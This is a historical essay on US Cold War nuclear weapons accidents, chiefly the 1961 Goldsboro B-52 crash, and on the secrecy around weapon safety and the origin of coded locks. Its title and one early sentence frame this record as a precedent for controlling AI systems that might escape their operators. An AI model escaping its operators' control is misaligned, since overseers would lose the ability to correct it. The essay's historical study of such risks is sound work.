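# Nuclear Weapons Accidents and the Institutions That Owned the Risk: The US Cold War Record and Its Use as a Precedent for AI

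## How a nuclear weapon can go off by mistake, and who had to prevent it

Nuclear weapons accidents are crashes, fires, drops and handling mistakes that damage or lose a nuclear weapon, or nearly set one off. The US military calls a serious one a Broken Arrow. The first on record came in February 1950, when the crew of a failing B-36 bomber jettisoned their bomb over the Pacific and bailed out. Weaver (2014), in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, counts four more that year and over thirty accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. He also reports that no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident or without orders.

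That record may be due to good engineering and discipline, luck, or some of each. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute at George Washington University that obtains government documents through freedom-of-information requests, calls the world "lucky" so far. There have been too few accidents to tell from the record alone. Suppose that thirty crashes had each carried a 1 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, which would be an unacceptably high risk. There would still be about a 74 percent chance that none of them caused one. Judging the weapons' safety therefore required knowing how they worked and what crashes did to them, and for most of the Cold War that knowledge stayed with the organizations that built and operated them. People still disagree about whether this arrangement made the weapons safer or only made the danger harder to see, and that disagreement now bears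 on who should control AI systems that might escape their operators.

### From high explosive to nuclear yield

Most American weapons of the period worked by implosion. A core of fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium) sits inside a sphere of ordinary high explosive. Detonators around the sphere fire at the same instant, and the explosive squeezes the core evenly. This starts a runaway chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. In a hydrogen bomb, this fission explosion then ignites a second stage. The detonators need a high-voltage pulse, which the weapon's electrical system supplies once a series of switches has closed. Closing these switches is called arming the weapon.

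A stray current or a wrong switch setting could arm and fire the weapon as designed but at the wrong time, producing its full yield. A fire or a crash could also set off the high explosive directly. The explosion then starts at one point and compresses the core unevenly, so a well-designed core flies apart before much of a chain reaction can develop. Designers call a weapon one-point safe if setting off its high explosive at a single point produces no significant nuclear yield. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a secret study by Sandia Corporation, which ran Sandia Laboratory, defines "significant" as anything above the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive. One-point safety does not protect against a fault that fires all the detonators together, or stop the explosive from scattering plutonium.

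Some weapons were one-point safe only while a mechanical device stayed in its safe position. The Sandia engineers warned that if the device moved before use, a crash that set off the explosive at one point could produce an unacceptable yield, whatever the state of the electrical system.

Until the mid-1950s, a much simpler safeguard made most of this unimportant. Crews kept the fissile core in a capsule apart from the bomb and inserted it only when they prepared the bomb for use. In April 1950, a B-29 flew into a mountain on Manzano Base, New Mexico, about three minutes after takeoff, killing the crew. The bomb case broke up, and some of the high explosive burned in the gasoline fire. The capsule was on board but outside the bomb, and the Department of Defense concluded in its accident summaries that a nuclear detonation "was not possible." It could rule out a detonation, rather than call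 it unlikely, because the explosive had no core to compress. R. N. Brodie, who wrote a classified safety history at Sandia in 1987, called the protection visible and "almost absolute," according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

Sealed-pit weapons, which entered the stockpile in the later 1950s, had the core built permanently into the high explosive instead of kept separate until needed. The design made better use of scarce fissile material, produced high yields at low weight, and let a bomber or missile stand ready with nothing left to insert. But everything needed for a nuclear explosion was now always together, including on the runway and in the air. Preventing an accidental nuclear explosion now depended on switches and sensors instead of physical separation. Because switches sometimes fail, nuclear safety in peacetime became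 a matter of how likely those failures were.

### Accidents and deliberate acts

An accidental detonation is a nuclear explosion that nobody intended. An unauthorized detonation is one that a person causes on purpose without valid orders. Engineers at Sandia Corporation divided the hazards into spontaneous equipment faults, faults caused by surroundings such as fire or shock, accidental human actions, and deliberate unauthorized actions. Their example of a spontaneous fault was the "sneak circuit," in which individually safe components interact to produce an unsafe condition. Their examples of accidental human actions were ordinary mistakes, such as a technician brushing against a switch on test equipment or troubleshooting a defective weapon with improvised gear. The deliberate category covered sabotage, psychosis, the seizure of American weapons stationed with allied forces, and a crew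 acting on faulty local intelligence or misjudging a nearby nuclear accident. An accidental explosion at one base could therefore lead to an unauthorized one at another.

Engineers can guard against accidents by putting several switches in a row, each responding to a different condition, because a fire or a bump is unlikely to trigger them all. A sensor can hold the circuit open until it registers the acceleration of a real launch, and a seal or a safety wire can keep an absent-minded technician from turning the wrong knob. But someone determined to fire the weapon can cut the wire. The Sandia engineers conceded that their existing measures were not necessarily as effective against such a person, and they favored coded switches inside the warhead. Iklé (1958) had already proposed locks on the weapons themselves in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a study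 for RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force. The engineers also saw a danger in coded switches, because an enemy who could interfere with the controls might disable a large part of the arsenal.

### Always, never, and the institutions in between

Their caution reflects what Weaver calls the "Always/Never" problem, that a nuclear weapon must always work when ordered and never work otherwise. These requirements conflict because any part that blocks accidental arming can also fail and leave a dud. When Sandia's engineers pressed for acceleration sensors on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that one more switch would hurt reliability. The requirements don't always conflict, though. Sandia's 1961 study includes the argument that a safer weapon might make a higher state of alert tolerable, which ought to appeal to an air force that wants bombers on alert.

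The institutions that shared the requirement weighed safety and readiness differently. Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range nuclear force, put readiness first. The Air Force wanted a third of SAC's bombers on constant ground alert by 1960, able to respond within fifteen minutes. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff in February 1959 that an accidental detonation was "extremely remote." He also complained about some of the safety controls and asked for "a point of balance" between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time." The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, ranked above SAC and advised the president on how and where the forces should move their weapons.

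Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take the nuclear program out of military hands. In the early years the AEC kept custody of the cores, so officers could not get a working bomb unless a civilian released one. Sealed pits ended this control without anyone having to argue against it, because handing over the bomb now meant handing over the core.

Three laboratories designed the weapons for the AEC. Los Alamos and Livermore (then called the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory) were responsible for the nuclear explosive, and Sandia for the electrical system, which contained most of the safety devices. The laboratories knew enough to find faults, but they also had to meet delivery dates. In 1954 a Sandia engineer reported trouble with the arming switch he was developing, and a vice president made clear to him that a delay was unacceptable. The engineer and his colleagues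 fixed the switch in time.

Congress oversaw the program through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which drew its members from both houses. The law required the AEC to keep the committee informed. The committee came closer than any other body in the system to representing the public, but it too did much of its work in closed session.

### What outsiders could know

The Atomic Energy Act made information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons Restricted Data. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most government secrets become classified only when an official decides they should be. A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, covers the military use of the weapons and, despite its name, is still classified. A serious study of whether a bomb might explode in a crash has to describe the bomb, so the law applied to safety studies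 as well as blueprints.

There was a real case for secrecy. William Stevens, who spent some thirty years on weapon safety at Sandia, worried that the military's thorough training manuals would teach a disloyal technician too much, and he recommended cutting them down and restricting their circulation. But his own work was restricted too. After retiring, he wrote a history of Sandia's safety work and prepared a pared-down version for wide official circulation, and the Department of Energy raised the classification of even that version. The National Security Archive requested the history in March 2014 and published it, with cuts, in November 2022, about two decades after Stevens wrote it. In it, he urges that the public realize that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known."

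Overseas, the government also refused to confirm or deny the presence of nuclear weapons at any particular place. This kept adversaries uncertain and spared allied governments awkward questions at home, but it left officials with little to say after an accident at a base whose weapons they did not acknowledge. In March 1958, after a nuclear mishap at an American air base in Morocco, George Vest, a political adviser at the US European Command, wrote that the chances of accidents would naturally increase as Western Europe became "saturated with nuclear stockpiles," and that both American diplomats and local officials needed to prepare for them.

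### The assurances of 1958

Secrecy kept senior officials, as well as the public, from learning about weapon hazards. Early in 1958 President Eisenhower and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, an optimistic account of weapon safety. According to the National Security Archive, neither Eisenhower nor Twining knew that a new design, the sealed-pit weapon, was entering the arsenal with new hazards. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, pointed out that their statements did not apply to these weapons. He warned that if the high explosive went off in a crash, plutonium would scatter beyond the area endangered by the explosion itself, and the authorities might have to evacuate people and clean up the ground.

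The Joint Chiefs wrote that safety controls, including "four separate control mechanisms" needed to detonate a weapon, reduced the risk of an inadvertent nuclear explosion to a "negligible factor." SAC needed the president's consent to fly the new weapons in peacetime, and that summer an officer made the case to Eisenhower in the *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958). SAC proposed to launch each unit's alert bombers once a year without notice, and to keep B-52s from Loring Air Force Base in Maine in the air around the clock with two weapons each. The program came to about 1,000 flights and about 1,750 "weapon maneuvers" in one fiscal year, with the same weapon often counted several times. The officer explained that no fully assembled, war-ready weapon had flown before because the older designs were too hazardous.

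He told Eisenhower that nobody could state absolutely that there was no chance of an inadvertent detonation, but that with proper safety controls the probability was extremely remote and "in fact it approaches zero." He argued that the weapons were one-point safe, so a crash or fire that set off the explosive would produce no nuclear yield. He also argued that a full explosion required a sequence of errors or failures on the same flight: the weapon had to be armed, the bomb rack had to unlock, and the bomb had to leave the aircraft.

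The second part depends on multiplying small probabilities. If three independent failures each happen once in a thousand flights, all three happen together once in a billion. That calculation fails if one event can cause all three. When a bomber broke up in midair over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the breakup released its bombs and pulled out their safety pins in the same few seconds. The surviving text of the briefing does not discuss failures with a common cause, though several passages have been cut.

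The officer concluded that the military need for the flights far outweighed the peacetime risks. Eisenhower gave his approval, and the U.S. Air Force's *DOD Maneuver of Special Munitions* (November 1958) refers to it.

### The survey of 1959 and its one number

In February 1959 Sandia, with help from Los Alamos and Livermore, completed a secret survey of weapon safety, partly at the Defense Department's request. Carl Carlson, a young physicist, apparently drafted it. Carlson argued that as long as the military needed weapons in a high state of readiness, nuclear safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages." He thought that absolute safety was an illusion and that a useful weapon required some compromise on safety, which he admitted was uncomfortable. The National Security Archive obtained the survey through a declassification request and published a redacted copy in 2014.

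Carlson did not flatly contradict the briefing. The briefing officer had conceded that no absolute assurance was possible, and Carlson put the risk of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million, which approaches zero by most people's standards. They disagreed about what such a number covers. Carlson's figure excluded human error, so it does not cover the technician with the improvised tester or the "overzealous" officer whom he listed among the hazards. It also does not cover a weapon in a burning aircraft, if by "spontaneous" he meant what his colleagues meant two years later. They treated faults caused by fire and shock as a separate hazard, whose probability was relatively small but could "never be assumed to be negligible," very nearly the Joint Chiefs' own word. They called human behavior the least understood major factor in nuclear safety. The most impressive figure in the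 survey therefore applies to the hazard that worried the engineers least. Military planners had complained in 1957 that such estimates gave an unrealistic picture of safety, since random component failures were a small matter beside human error.

A probability also has to specify the number of weapons and the period it covers. If one in a hundred million is the yearly chance for a single weapon, which is only one way to read it, then an arsenal of ten thousand weapons carries one chance in ten thousand each year. Whether the weapons are in storage or on aircraft matters even more. Weaver, drawing on the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of weapon safety, describes a military study that gave one chance in ten million over the lifetime of a weapon kept in storage. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, the same study's figures came to one chance in five every decade for a hydrogen bomb and 100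 percent for an atomic bomb.

The Army had meanwhile tried, in a 1955 study, to work out how much risk the country should accept. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, reconstructs the study's method from a later military document. The Army's analysts took the major American disasters of the previous fifty years, converted each into an equivalent nuclear yield based on its deaths and damage, and inferred that a nation that had survived those disasters could survive accidental explosions at the same rate. The acceptable risk was 1 in 100,000 a year for weapons above 10 megatons, 1 in 125 for weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons, and 1 in 20 for weapons of 0.1 to 1 kiloton. At 1 in 20 a year, the chance of at least one small nuclear explosion over ten years is about 40 percent. Hellman thinks the work was sloppy. He estimates that natural disasters kill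 roughly 500 Americans a year, and at that level a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the largest weapons makes sense only if a single accident would kill 50 million people.

The officers who reviewed the Army's figures in 1957 had a different objection. They observed that people accept an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas after a nuclear accident they would probably blame "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists, and political pressure might then curtail the weapons programs. Carlson also feared this. He wrote that an accidental explosion might be mistaken for the start of a nuclear war, and that even if it wasn't, it could provoke "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness." These fears gave the weapons establishment a strong reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about the ones that happened, since secrecy could limit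 the public alarm.

Even Carlson, who held the necessary clearances and worked for the laboratory that designed the safety devices, could not count on getting full information. He had to collect his accident data from armed services that the Archive describes as "recalcitrant." His two main recommendations were that the Defense Department set up a channel to report every accident and incident to the AEC, and that a single policy cover all hazards and their causes, likelihood and consequences. By October 1961 each service had a formal reporting system, but Sandia Corporation's engineers were still asking for the data to be collected centrally. Above all, they wanted a record of exposure, meaning how many weapons had been in situations where something could go wrong and for how long, because without it they could not calculate an accident rate even from a complete list of accidents.

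## The Goldsboro bomber crash of 1961

Nine months before Sandia's engineers asked for that record, a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and two hydrogen bombs fell on farmland north of Goldsboro. Neither exploded, but one went through nearly every step a Mark 39 goes through on its way to a target, and people have argued ever since about how close it came to exploding.

### The flight and the break-up

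The bomber belonged to Seymour Johnson Air Force Base, near Goldsboro. It was on airborne alert, the SAC practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, and its route ran over the Atlantic and the East Coast. SAC had doubled the number of these flights to twelve a day nine days before the crash.

H. D. Bickelman of Sandia, who flew in from New Mexico that night, reconstructed the flight in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961). During refueling over the Atlantic, the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the B-52's right wing and pulled away. Controllers at Seymour Johnson told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off fuel. The leak then apparently became a major rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The pilot still had control, so the base told him to land. Following normal procedure,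 he was rehearsing the landing at about 10,000 feet to check the aircraft's handling when it apparently lost all or part of a wing and stopped responding.

The pilot ordered the crew out, and five of the eight men survived. The aircraft hit the ground at about 12:30 a.m. on January 24, scattering wreckage along a mile and a half of its flight path. The co-pilot, Major Richard Rardin, saw other parachutes against the glow of the wreckage, came down through some trees and walked toward lights, according to a recollection reprinted in WTKR's *Newly declassified report details how two nuclear bombs nearly detonated* (2014).

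The survivors reported that both bombs were still aboard when they jumped, with all the switches at "safe." Bickelman could not establish exactly how the bombs came loose, but searchers found the rack that had held one of them nearly whole, with the pins still in its release mechanism and a large piece of the aircraft attached to one side. The lock had held while the structure around it tore away. In the 1958 briefing for Eisenhower, SAC's officer had listed the unlocking of the rack among the separate failures that an accidental explosion would require, but at Goldsboro a bomb left the aircraft with its rack still locked.

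### How a Mark 39 arms itself

Each bomb weighed about 10,000 pounds and had a yield of 3.8 megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both were sealed-pit weapons.

The crew prepared a bomb for use partly by electrical signal and partly by hand. The pilot operated a readiness switch, the T-380, which let the navigator use the T-249, a control box in his compartment. The T-249 sent a 28-volt signal that turned the MC-772, or Arm/Safe switch, inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm." Separately, safing pins held a set of arming rods in place inside the bomb, and the crew could pull the pins from the cockpit with a lanyard. On airborne alert, the rules required seals on the rack lock and both cockpit controls, and pins in the rods.

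Many accounts confuse the T-249 with the MC-772. Even the National Security Archive called the bomb's own switch the T-249 in 2014 and again in 2022. The difference matters because the T-249 stayed with the aircraft, while the MC-772 fell with the bomb.

Once a bomb dropped, the rest of the sequence ran automatically. The fall pulled out the arming rods, which set off a small generator. A pulse from the generator started a low-voltage battery and a timer. After the bomb had fallen far enough, a pressure switch closed and passed the battery's current to the Arm/Safe switch. If the crew had set that switch to "arm," the current connected the firing set, which stores the charge for the detonators, to a high-voltage battery. After 42 seconds, the timer started the high-voltage battery, which charged the firing set. When the nose struck the ground, a crush switch released the charge into the detonators.

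Bickelman and the AEC's observer at the site, Ross Speer, recorded how far each bomb had gone:

| Component | Weapon 1 (parachute opened) | Weapon 2 (free fall) |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Out | Out |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Timer | Ran its full 42 seconds | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/Safe switch (MC-772) | Safe | Looked armed, but contacts never reached "arm" |
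| Firing set | Not charged | Not charged |

### Weapon 1

The first bomb left the aircraft at about 9,000 feet. The holes for its safing pins were undamaged, so the pins must have come out fairly straight, as if a crew member had pulled them. Bickelman reasoned that the break-up of the aircraft had pulled them out by tugging on their lanyard, which ran to the pilots' compartment.

From then on the bomb behaved as it would have over a target, except that the Arm/Safe switch did not turn. The rods came out, the generator started the low-voltage battery and the timer, the parachute opened, and the pressure switch closed. The timer ran down and started the high-voltage battery. The bomb landed upright with its nose 18 inches into the sandy soil and its parachute in the trees, and the impact crushed the contact fuze in the nose, the last step in the sequence. Because the Arm/Safe switch had blocked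 the current from the low-voltage battery, the firing set never charged, and the crushed fuze had no charge to release.

A bomb disposal team cut the tube between the core and the reservoir of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the first-stage explosion, and took the weapon apart. The crash had badly burned the navigator's compartment, and the recovered fragments of the T-249 cockpit controls did not show how the crew had set them. Bickelman inferred from the condition of the bombs that the controls had been at "safe." The evidence that the crew had done everything correctly is therefore the survivors' accounts and the condition of the bombs.

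### Weapon 2

The second bomb separated from the aircraft at a much lower altitude. Bickelman estimated from the running time of its timer that the arming rods came out at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, but he cautioned that nobody knew how fast the bomb was already moving. Its parachute did not open, although the deployment mechanism had apparently worked. The bomb hit the ground at full speed, left a crater five feet deep and nine feet wide, and buried itself about fifteen feet down.

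The bomb's high explosive did not go off, although the first people to see the crater thought it had. At the end of January, despite groundwater and cave-ins, diggers recovered the first stage, which held the explosive, from about 20 feet down. They never recovered the second stage, which contained enriched uranium. The government later paid the landowner $1,000 for an easement that forbids digging more than five feet down at the spot.

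When the disposal team reached the Arm/Safe switch, they found the indicator drum at "arm." Speer wrote that he and his colleagues "wondered why bomb No. 2 had been a dud." They examined the switch more closely and found that the impact had turned the drum but had also broken the moving contacts away from the shaft that should have turned them. Electrically, the switch was in neither position, and Bickelman found every indication that the contacts had never moved to "arm."

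A properly armed switch would have made no difference to this bomb, because its timer still had nearly half a minute to run and its high-voltage battery had not started. Without a parachute, a Mark 39 had to fall from at least 35,000 feet for its timer to run out.

The drum has misled people since. In June 2014, the National Security Archive published the main Sandia analysis of the accident, written in February 1961 by J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, and at first took it to mean that Weapon 2 had come closer to detonating. Boing Boing's *New truths revealed about 1961* (2014) preserves that reading, in which the weapon could have detonated if the shock had not also damaged the switch contacts. The journalist Eric Schlosser pointed out the mistake, and within two days the Archive corrected its page to name Weapon 1. Readers of UNC Libraries' *Is anyone else surprised at the wide attention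 being given this account* had already noticed that a local history from 2008 and the newspapers of 2013 disagreed about which bomb had nearly exploded. The Archive's corrected page still describes Weapon 2 as "virtually armed," which is too strong, because the drum turned but the contacts did not.

### How close it came

Sandia's engineers agreed on what had happened to each part but drew different lessons from it. In his summary, Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner" and that the weapons had caused no hazard. Further on, he wrote that the Arm/Safe switch, "the primary safing device," had prevented the full operation of Weapon 1. De Montmollin and Hoagland also found that the switch had worked. But they worried about the lanyards, because if a bomber's break-up could pull the pins, nobody could rely on them to keep the arming sequence from starting.

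The accident alarmed Robert McNamara, who had become secretary of defense three days before it. In January 1963 he met with officials from the Defense and State Departments and argued against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. According to notes of the meeting quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), he described crashes in North Carolina and Texas in which chance alone, "literally the failure of two wires to cross," had prevented a nuclear explosion. Schlosser identifies the Texas crash as a B-47 that caught fire on takeoff near Abilene with another Mark 39 aboard. The bomb's high explosive went off, but without a nuclear yield. The remark about wires fits Goldsboro better, because a short circuit there could in principle have put 28 volts on the line to the Arm/Safe switch. However, McNamara was arguing for a policy, and the notes are someone else's summary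 of what he said.

In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, checked a popular account of the accident for errors. He found several, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed with its main point. Jones counted four mechanisms meant to prevent an accidental explosion. Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* summarizes his memo as saying that two of them were "not effective in the air" and a third failed during the fall. That left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the country and a major catastrophe. Jones thought it credible that a short circuit in a mid-air break-up could reach the arming line. He concluded that this version of the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert in the B-52.

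Other counts differ. KVPR's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* recalls McNamara telling the public in 1983 that the bomb had gone through six of the seven steps to detonation, and in another long-lived version, five of six interlocking safety devices failed. The totals vary because most of the items are steps in arming the bomb, and only some of them are also barriers to an accident. Engineers designed the pressure switch and the timer to respond to a fall, and a bomb thrown from a disintegrating aircraft falls much as a dropped one does. These devices protect a bomb in storage or on a parked aircraft, which is presumably what Jones had in mind when he discounted two of his four. Once a bomb was in the air, only the pins and the Arm/Safe switch could prevent a detonation, and the break-up had pulled the pins out of both bombs.

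The remaining switch was of a type that sometimes operated by accident. Wellerstein quotes a film that Sandia made for its own staff, in which an engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents where the ready-safe switch was operated inadvertently" (the ready-safe switch is another name for the Arm/Safe switch). This figure can't be converted into a failure rate without the exposure record that Sandia lacked in 1961. R. N. Brodie, in his classified history of 1987, recorded that stray currents had turned switches of this type many times. Any 28-volt source would turn one, and he asked how anyone could argue that no such voltage would ever reach a wire that might be tens of feet long. He concluded that if the switch in Weapon 1 had turned by accident before the break-up, the bomb would have exploded.

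The opposing view is that the safeguard worked as its designers intended. A weapons-accident blog quoted in *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961*, a thread on Physics Forums, calls the story "unfounded hysteria" and says the bomb was never one step from exploding, because two crew members first had to send it aircraft power at a specific voltage and current for a specific length of time. This is a fair description of how a crew armed the weapon, and if the switch needed a sustained current, a momentary spark would not have turned it. But the safeguards against a careless or disloyal crew (the two crew members, the readiness switch, the T-249 and the seals) all controlled the bomb through the same line. A short circuit between the T-249 and the bomb could bypass all of them at once.

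Some readers in 2013 also saw little reason to worry because an implosion bomb cannot explode unless all its detonators fire at the same instant. Wellerstein answers that this objection doesn't apply to Goldsboro, where the bomb's own firing system would have set them all off together. The bomb would have exploded at ground level, which produces the most fallout. He estimates that the plume would have contaminated tens of thousands of square miles to a hazardous level, and nearly a thousand square miles to a fatal one.

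William Stevens, the Sandia safety engineer, said in the film that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed," and others could say that all but one switch had operated. Both descriptions are accurate, but they support different conclusions. The Arm/Safe switch in Weapon 1 stayed where the crew had left it. Nobody has shown that a stray current reached it that night, so the accident is little evidence of whether the switch would have stayed there if one had. Jones's conclusion does not depend on knowing the odds. A bomb that flew around the clock over the United States could lose all but one of its protections in a single structural failure, and the last one was a switch that Sandia knew could turn by accident.

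### What changed afterwards

In January 1960, a year before the crash, the weapons program had approved a modification called Alt 197, which replaced the Arm/Safe switch with a new model, the MC-1288. In the old design, the low-voltage battery could start while the switch was at "safe," so a bomb in free fall had live current inside it. The new design blocked the generator's pulse from reaching the battery unless someone had set the switch to "arm." This made the safing pins and their lanyards unnecessary.

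General Power of SAC had also wanted to get rid of the lanyards. In his letter of February 1959, he complained about them and other safety controls and suggested arrangements he thought would work better operationally. The operators and the safety engineers thus wanted to remove the same part, though for different reasons. A year after the approval, technicians had still not modified either bomb on the Goldsboro aircraft. De Montmollin and Hoagland urged that the change go as quickly as possible to every weapon of the family on airborne alert, and the military withdrew unmodified Mark 39s of this version from deployment until technicians had fitted the new switch.

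The new switch got its first test within weeks, when another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, with two Mark 39s aboard. WTKR notes that safety devices prevented both from detonating. The bombs had the modification and their switches were set to "safe," but investigators found that the low-voltage battery in one of them had fired. They thought the impact had made the generator produce a pulse, which a short circuit in a cable had carried around the switch. The bomb was still far from exploding. But the crash had probably crossed two wires and sent current past a switch meant to block it, so the short circuit that Jones called credible is hard to dismiss.

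The aircraft took longer to fix. The B-52G carried fuel inside the structure of its wings, which were under about 60 percent more stress in flight than those of older models. The Air Force strengthened the B-52G's wings in 1964.

SAC continued its airborne alert flights. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, credits President Kennedy with ordering a reduction in SAC's alert activity after the accident, along with coded locks on the weapons. SAC's own histories show no reduction in the flights. They describe a succession of airborne alert operations through 1961 and still put the number of flights at twelve a day in late 1962. Coded locks are meant to prevent people from using a bomb without orders, which nobody at Goldsboro had tried to do. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, points out in Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013)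 that the Pentagon stopped the flights only in 1968, after two more crashes.

### What the public learned, and when

The Air Force issued press releases about the crash at once, and by Tuesday evening the local newspapers had reported that the aircraft was carrying two nuclear weapons. Officials said that both were safe and that there was no radiological hazard. Newspapers across the country called the weapons "unarmed" and warned people to stay away because of the high explosive. Bickelman wrote that the local papers dropped the subject after a second day of human-interest stories. He thought the Air Force had handled the publicity in a "highly competent manner."

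Whoever assured the press that both weapons were safe could not yet have known this about Weapon 2. Searchers did not definitely locate it until late on Friday afternoon, and as of Wednesday morning the people at the site believed that its explosive had detonated. The word "unarmed" was accurate for Weapon 1 in that its Arm/Safe switch was at "safe," but readers could not have learned from it that the rest of the bomb's arming sequence had run to the end.

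Senior officials heard more. Within days of leaving the site, Speer and Bickelman briefed the general in charge of the AEC's weapons division and the Pentagon's chief adviser on atomic energy. Sandia made 21 copies of Bickelman's report for the laboratories, the AEC, SAC and a few military offices.

Outsiders learned parts of the story over the following decades. At a hearing in March 1961, members of Congress questioned a SAC representative about Goldsboro and other accidents. The physicist Ralph Lapp published an account in 1962 that gave the yield as 24 megatons and mentioned only one bomb. McNamara's remark followed in 1983. Smithsonian Magazine's *The US Nearly Nuked North Carolina* reports that the military insisted for years that the bombs had never been in danger of detonating. Outsiders could not disprove this because the technical reports were classified.

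Even insiders with access to classified information kept inaccurate records of accidents. An official 1988 SAC history claimed that the alert operation had been without incident until 1966, which the political scientist Scott Sagan has cited as a sign that the command had forgotten several accidents. Brodie's 1987 history, written at the laboratory that had taken the bombs apart, stated that the high explosive in Weapon 2 had detonated on impact, although Bickelman had ruled that out in February 1961.

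In September 2013 *The Guardian* published Jones's memo, which Schlosser had obtained through a freedom-of-information request while researching his book *Command and Control*. The Los Angeles Times article *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) was typical of the coverage that followed. WILL, a public broadcaster in Illinois, reported that the government had acknowledged the accident before but had never made public how close the bomb came to detonating. Krepon saw nothing new in the coverage, and the UNC librarians thought the local history of 2008 had already told most of the story. Anyone who had followed Lapp and McNamara did already know the outline, but the memo added the judgment of the person responsible for weapon safety at Sandia. It was written for colleagues rather than the public, and it directly contradicted the official assurances.

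Old errors persisted after the release. Bateman repeated Lapp's figure of 24 megatons and placed the crash over Greensboro, about a hundred miles from Goldsboro. The location error also appears in the title of Sandia's own analysis. An older account reproduced in *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* describes the bombs as falling "without nuclear capsule," but according to a correction on the same page, they were most likely sealed-pit weapons.

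The June 2014 release of de Montmollin and Hoagland's analysis, still heavily cut, let outsiders follow what happened to the two bombs part by part for the first time. In 2021 the Department of Energy released a much fuller version to Government Attic, a website that publishes documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Bickelman's report came out with it, sixty years after he wrote it, with deletions remaining in the pages on Weapon 2. The National Security Archive republished both documents in November 2022 and found that they confirmed Jones's account of the switch. Official language had also changed by then. In *Brush with Catastrophe*, a US National Archives blog post, Hancock writes that the United States "almost nuked itself."

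## Permissive action links: coded locks against unauthorized use

The safeguards on the Goldsboro bombs relied on a crew that followed orders. That was harder to guarantee in Europe, where the pilot often belonged to another country's air force. The United States responded with the permissive action link (PAL), a lock built into a weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code.

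### American bombs on allied runways

In the 1950s the United States feared a massive Soviet armored attack on Western Europe, but keeping enough American troops there to stop one was politically impossible. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that NATO relied on nuclear weapons instead. These included bombs, artillery shells, land mines and anti-aircraft missiles, and many went to allied units. The ally owned the aircraft or missile, while the United States was supposed to keep custody of the weapon until war came. Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has never held a security clearance, pieced together the history of the locks from public documents.

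In his RAND study of October 1958, Iklé had proposed more sensors as well as locks. The two devices guard against different people. A sensor can stop someone who tampers with a bomb in a storage bunker, but it does little to stop a pilot who takes off and drops his bomb over a real target, because his flight produces the conditions the sensor is designed to detect. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, a blog post, quotes Iklé's later recollection that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that one man could have set one off. His date looks early, since he was still arguing for locks a year later.

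In 1960, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked two consultants, the physicists Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and John Foster of Livermore, to look into coded locks. In November and December, five committee members inspected more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. By one later account, the inspectors found aircraft on alert in Germany and Turkey, loaded with ready-to-use bombs and with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible sign of American control was a teenage sentry with a carbine. When the sentry in Germany said he would shoot the pilot for trying to leave without permission, Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

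In a February letter to President Kennedy, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned of unauthorized use and accidental detonations under a "fictional" system of custody. Representative Chet Holifield, who signed the letter, singled out the Jupiter missile bases in Italy and Turkey. He also complained that the Defense Department had not given the committee adequate information about the NATO arrangements, although the law required it to. The committee had learned how allied bases handled American weapons by visiting them.

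Holifield explained his worries more fully in a closed hearing in September 1962, whose transcript the National Security Archive has published. He said that the United States had "technical custody" of the weapons but had, for practical purposes, turned them over to friendly nations. He feared espionage, sabotage, or what he called a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government or strong Communist infiltration. This fear had some basis. According to *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004), one French nuclear test was really a way to destroy a bomb before rebel generals in Algeria could seize it.

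The inspectors also found a base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Paris. If the lines had failed in a crisis, nobody at the base could have checked with him before using a weapon, and he could not have prevented its use.

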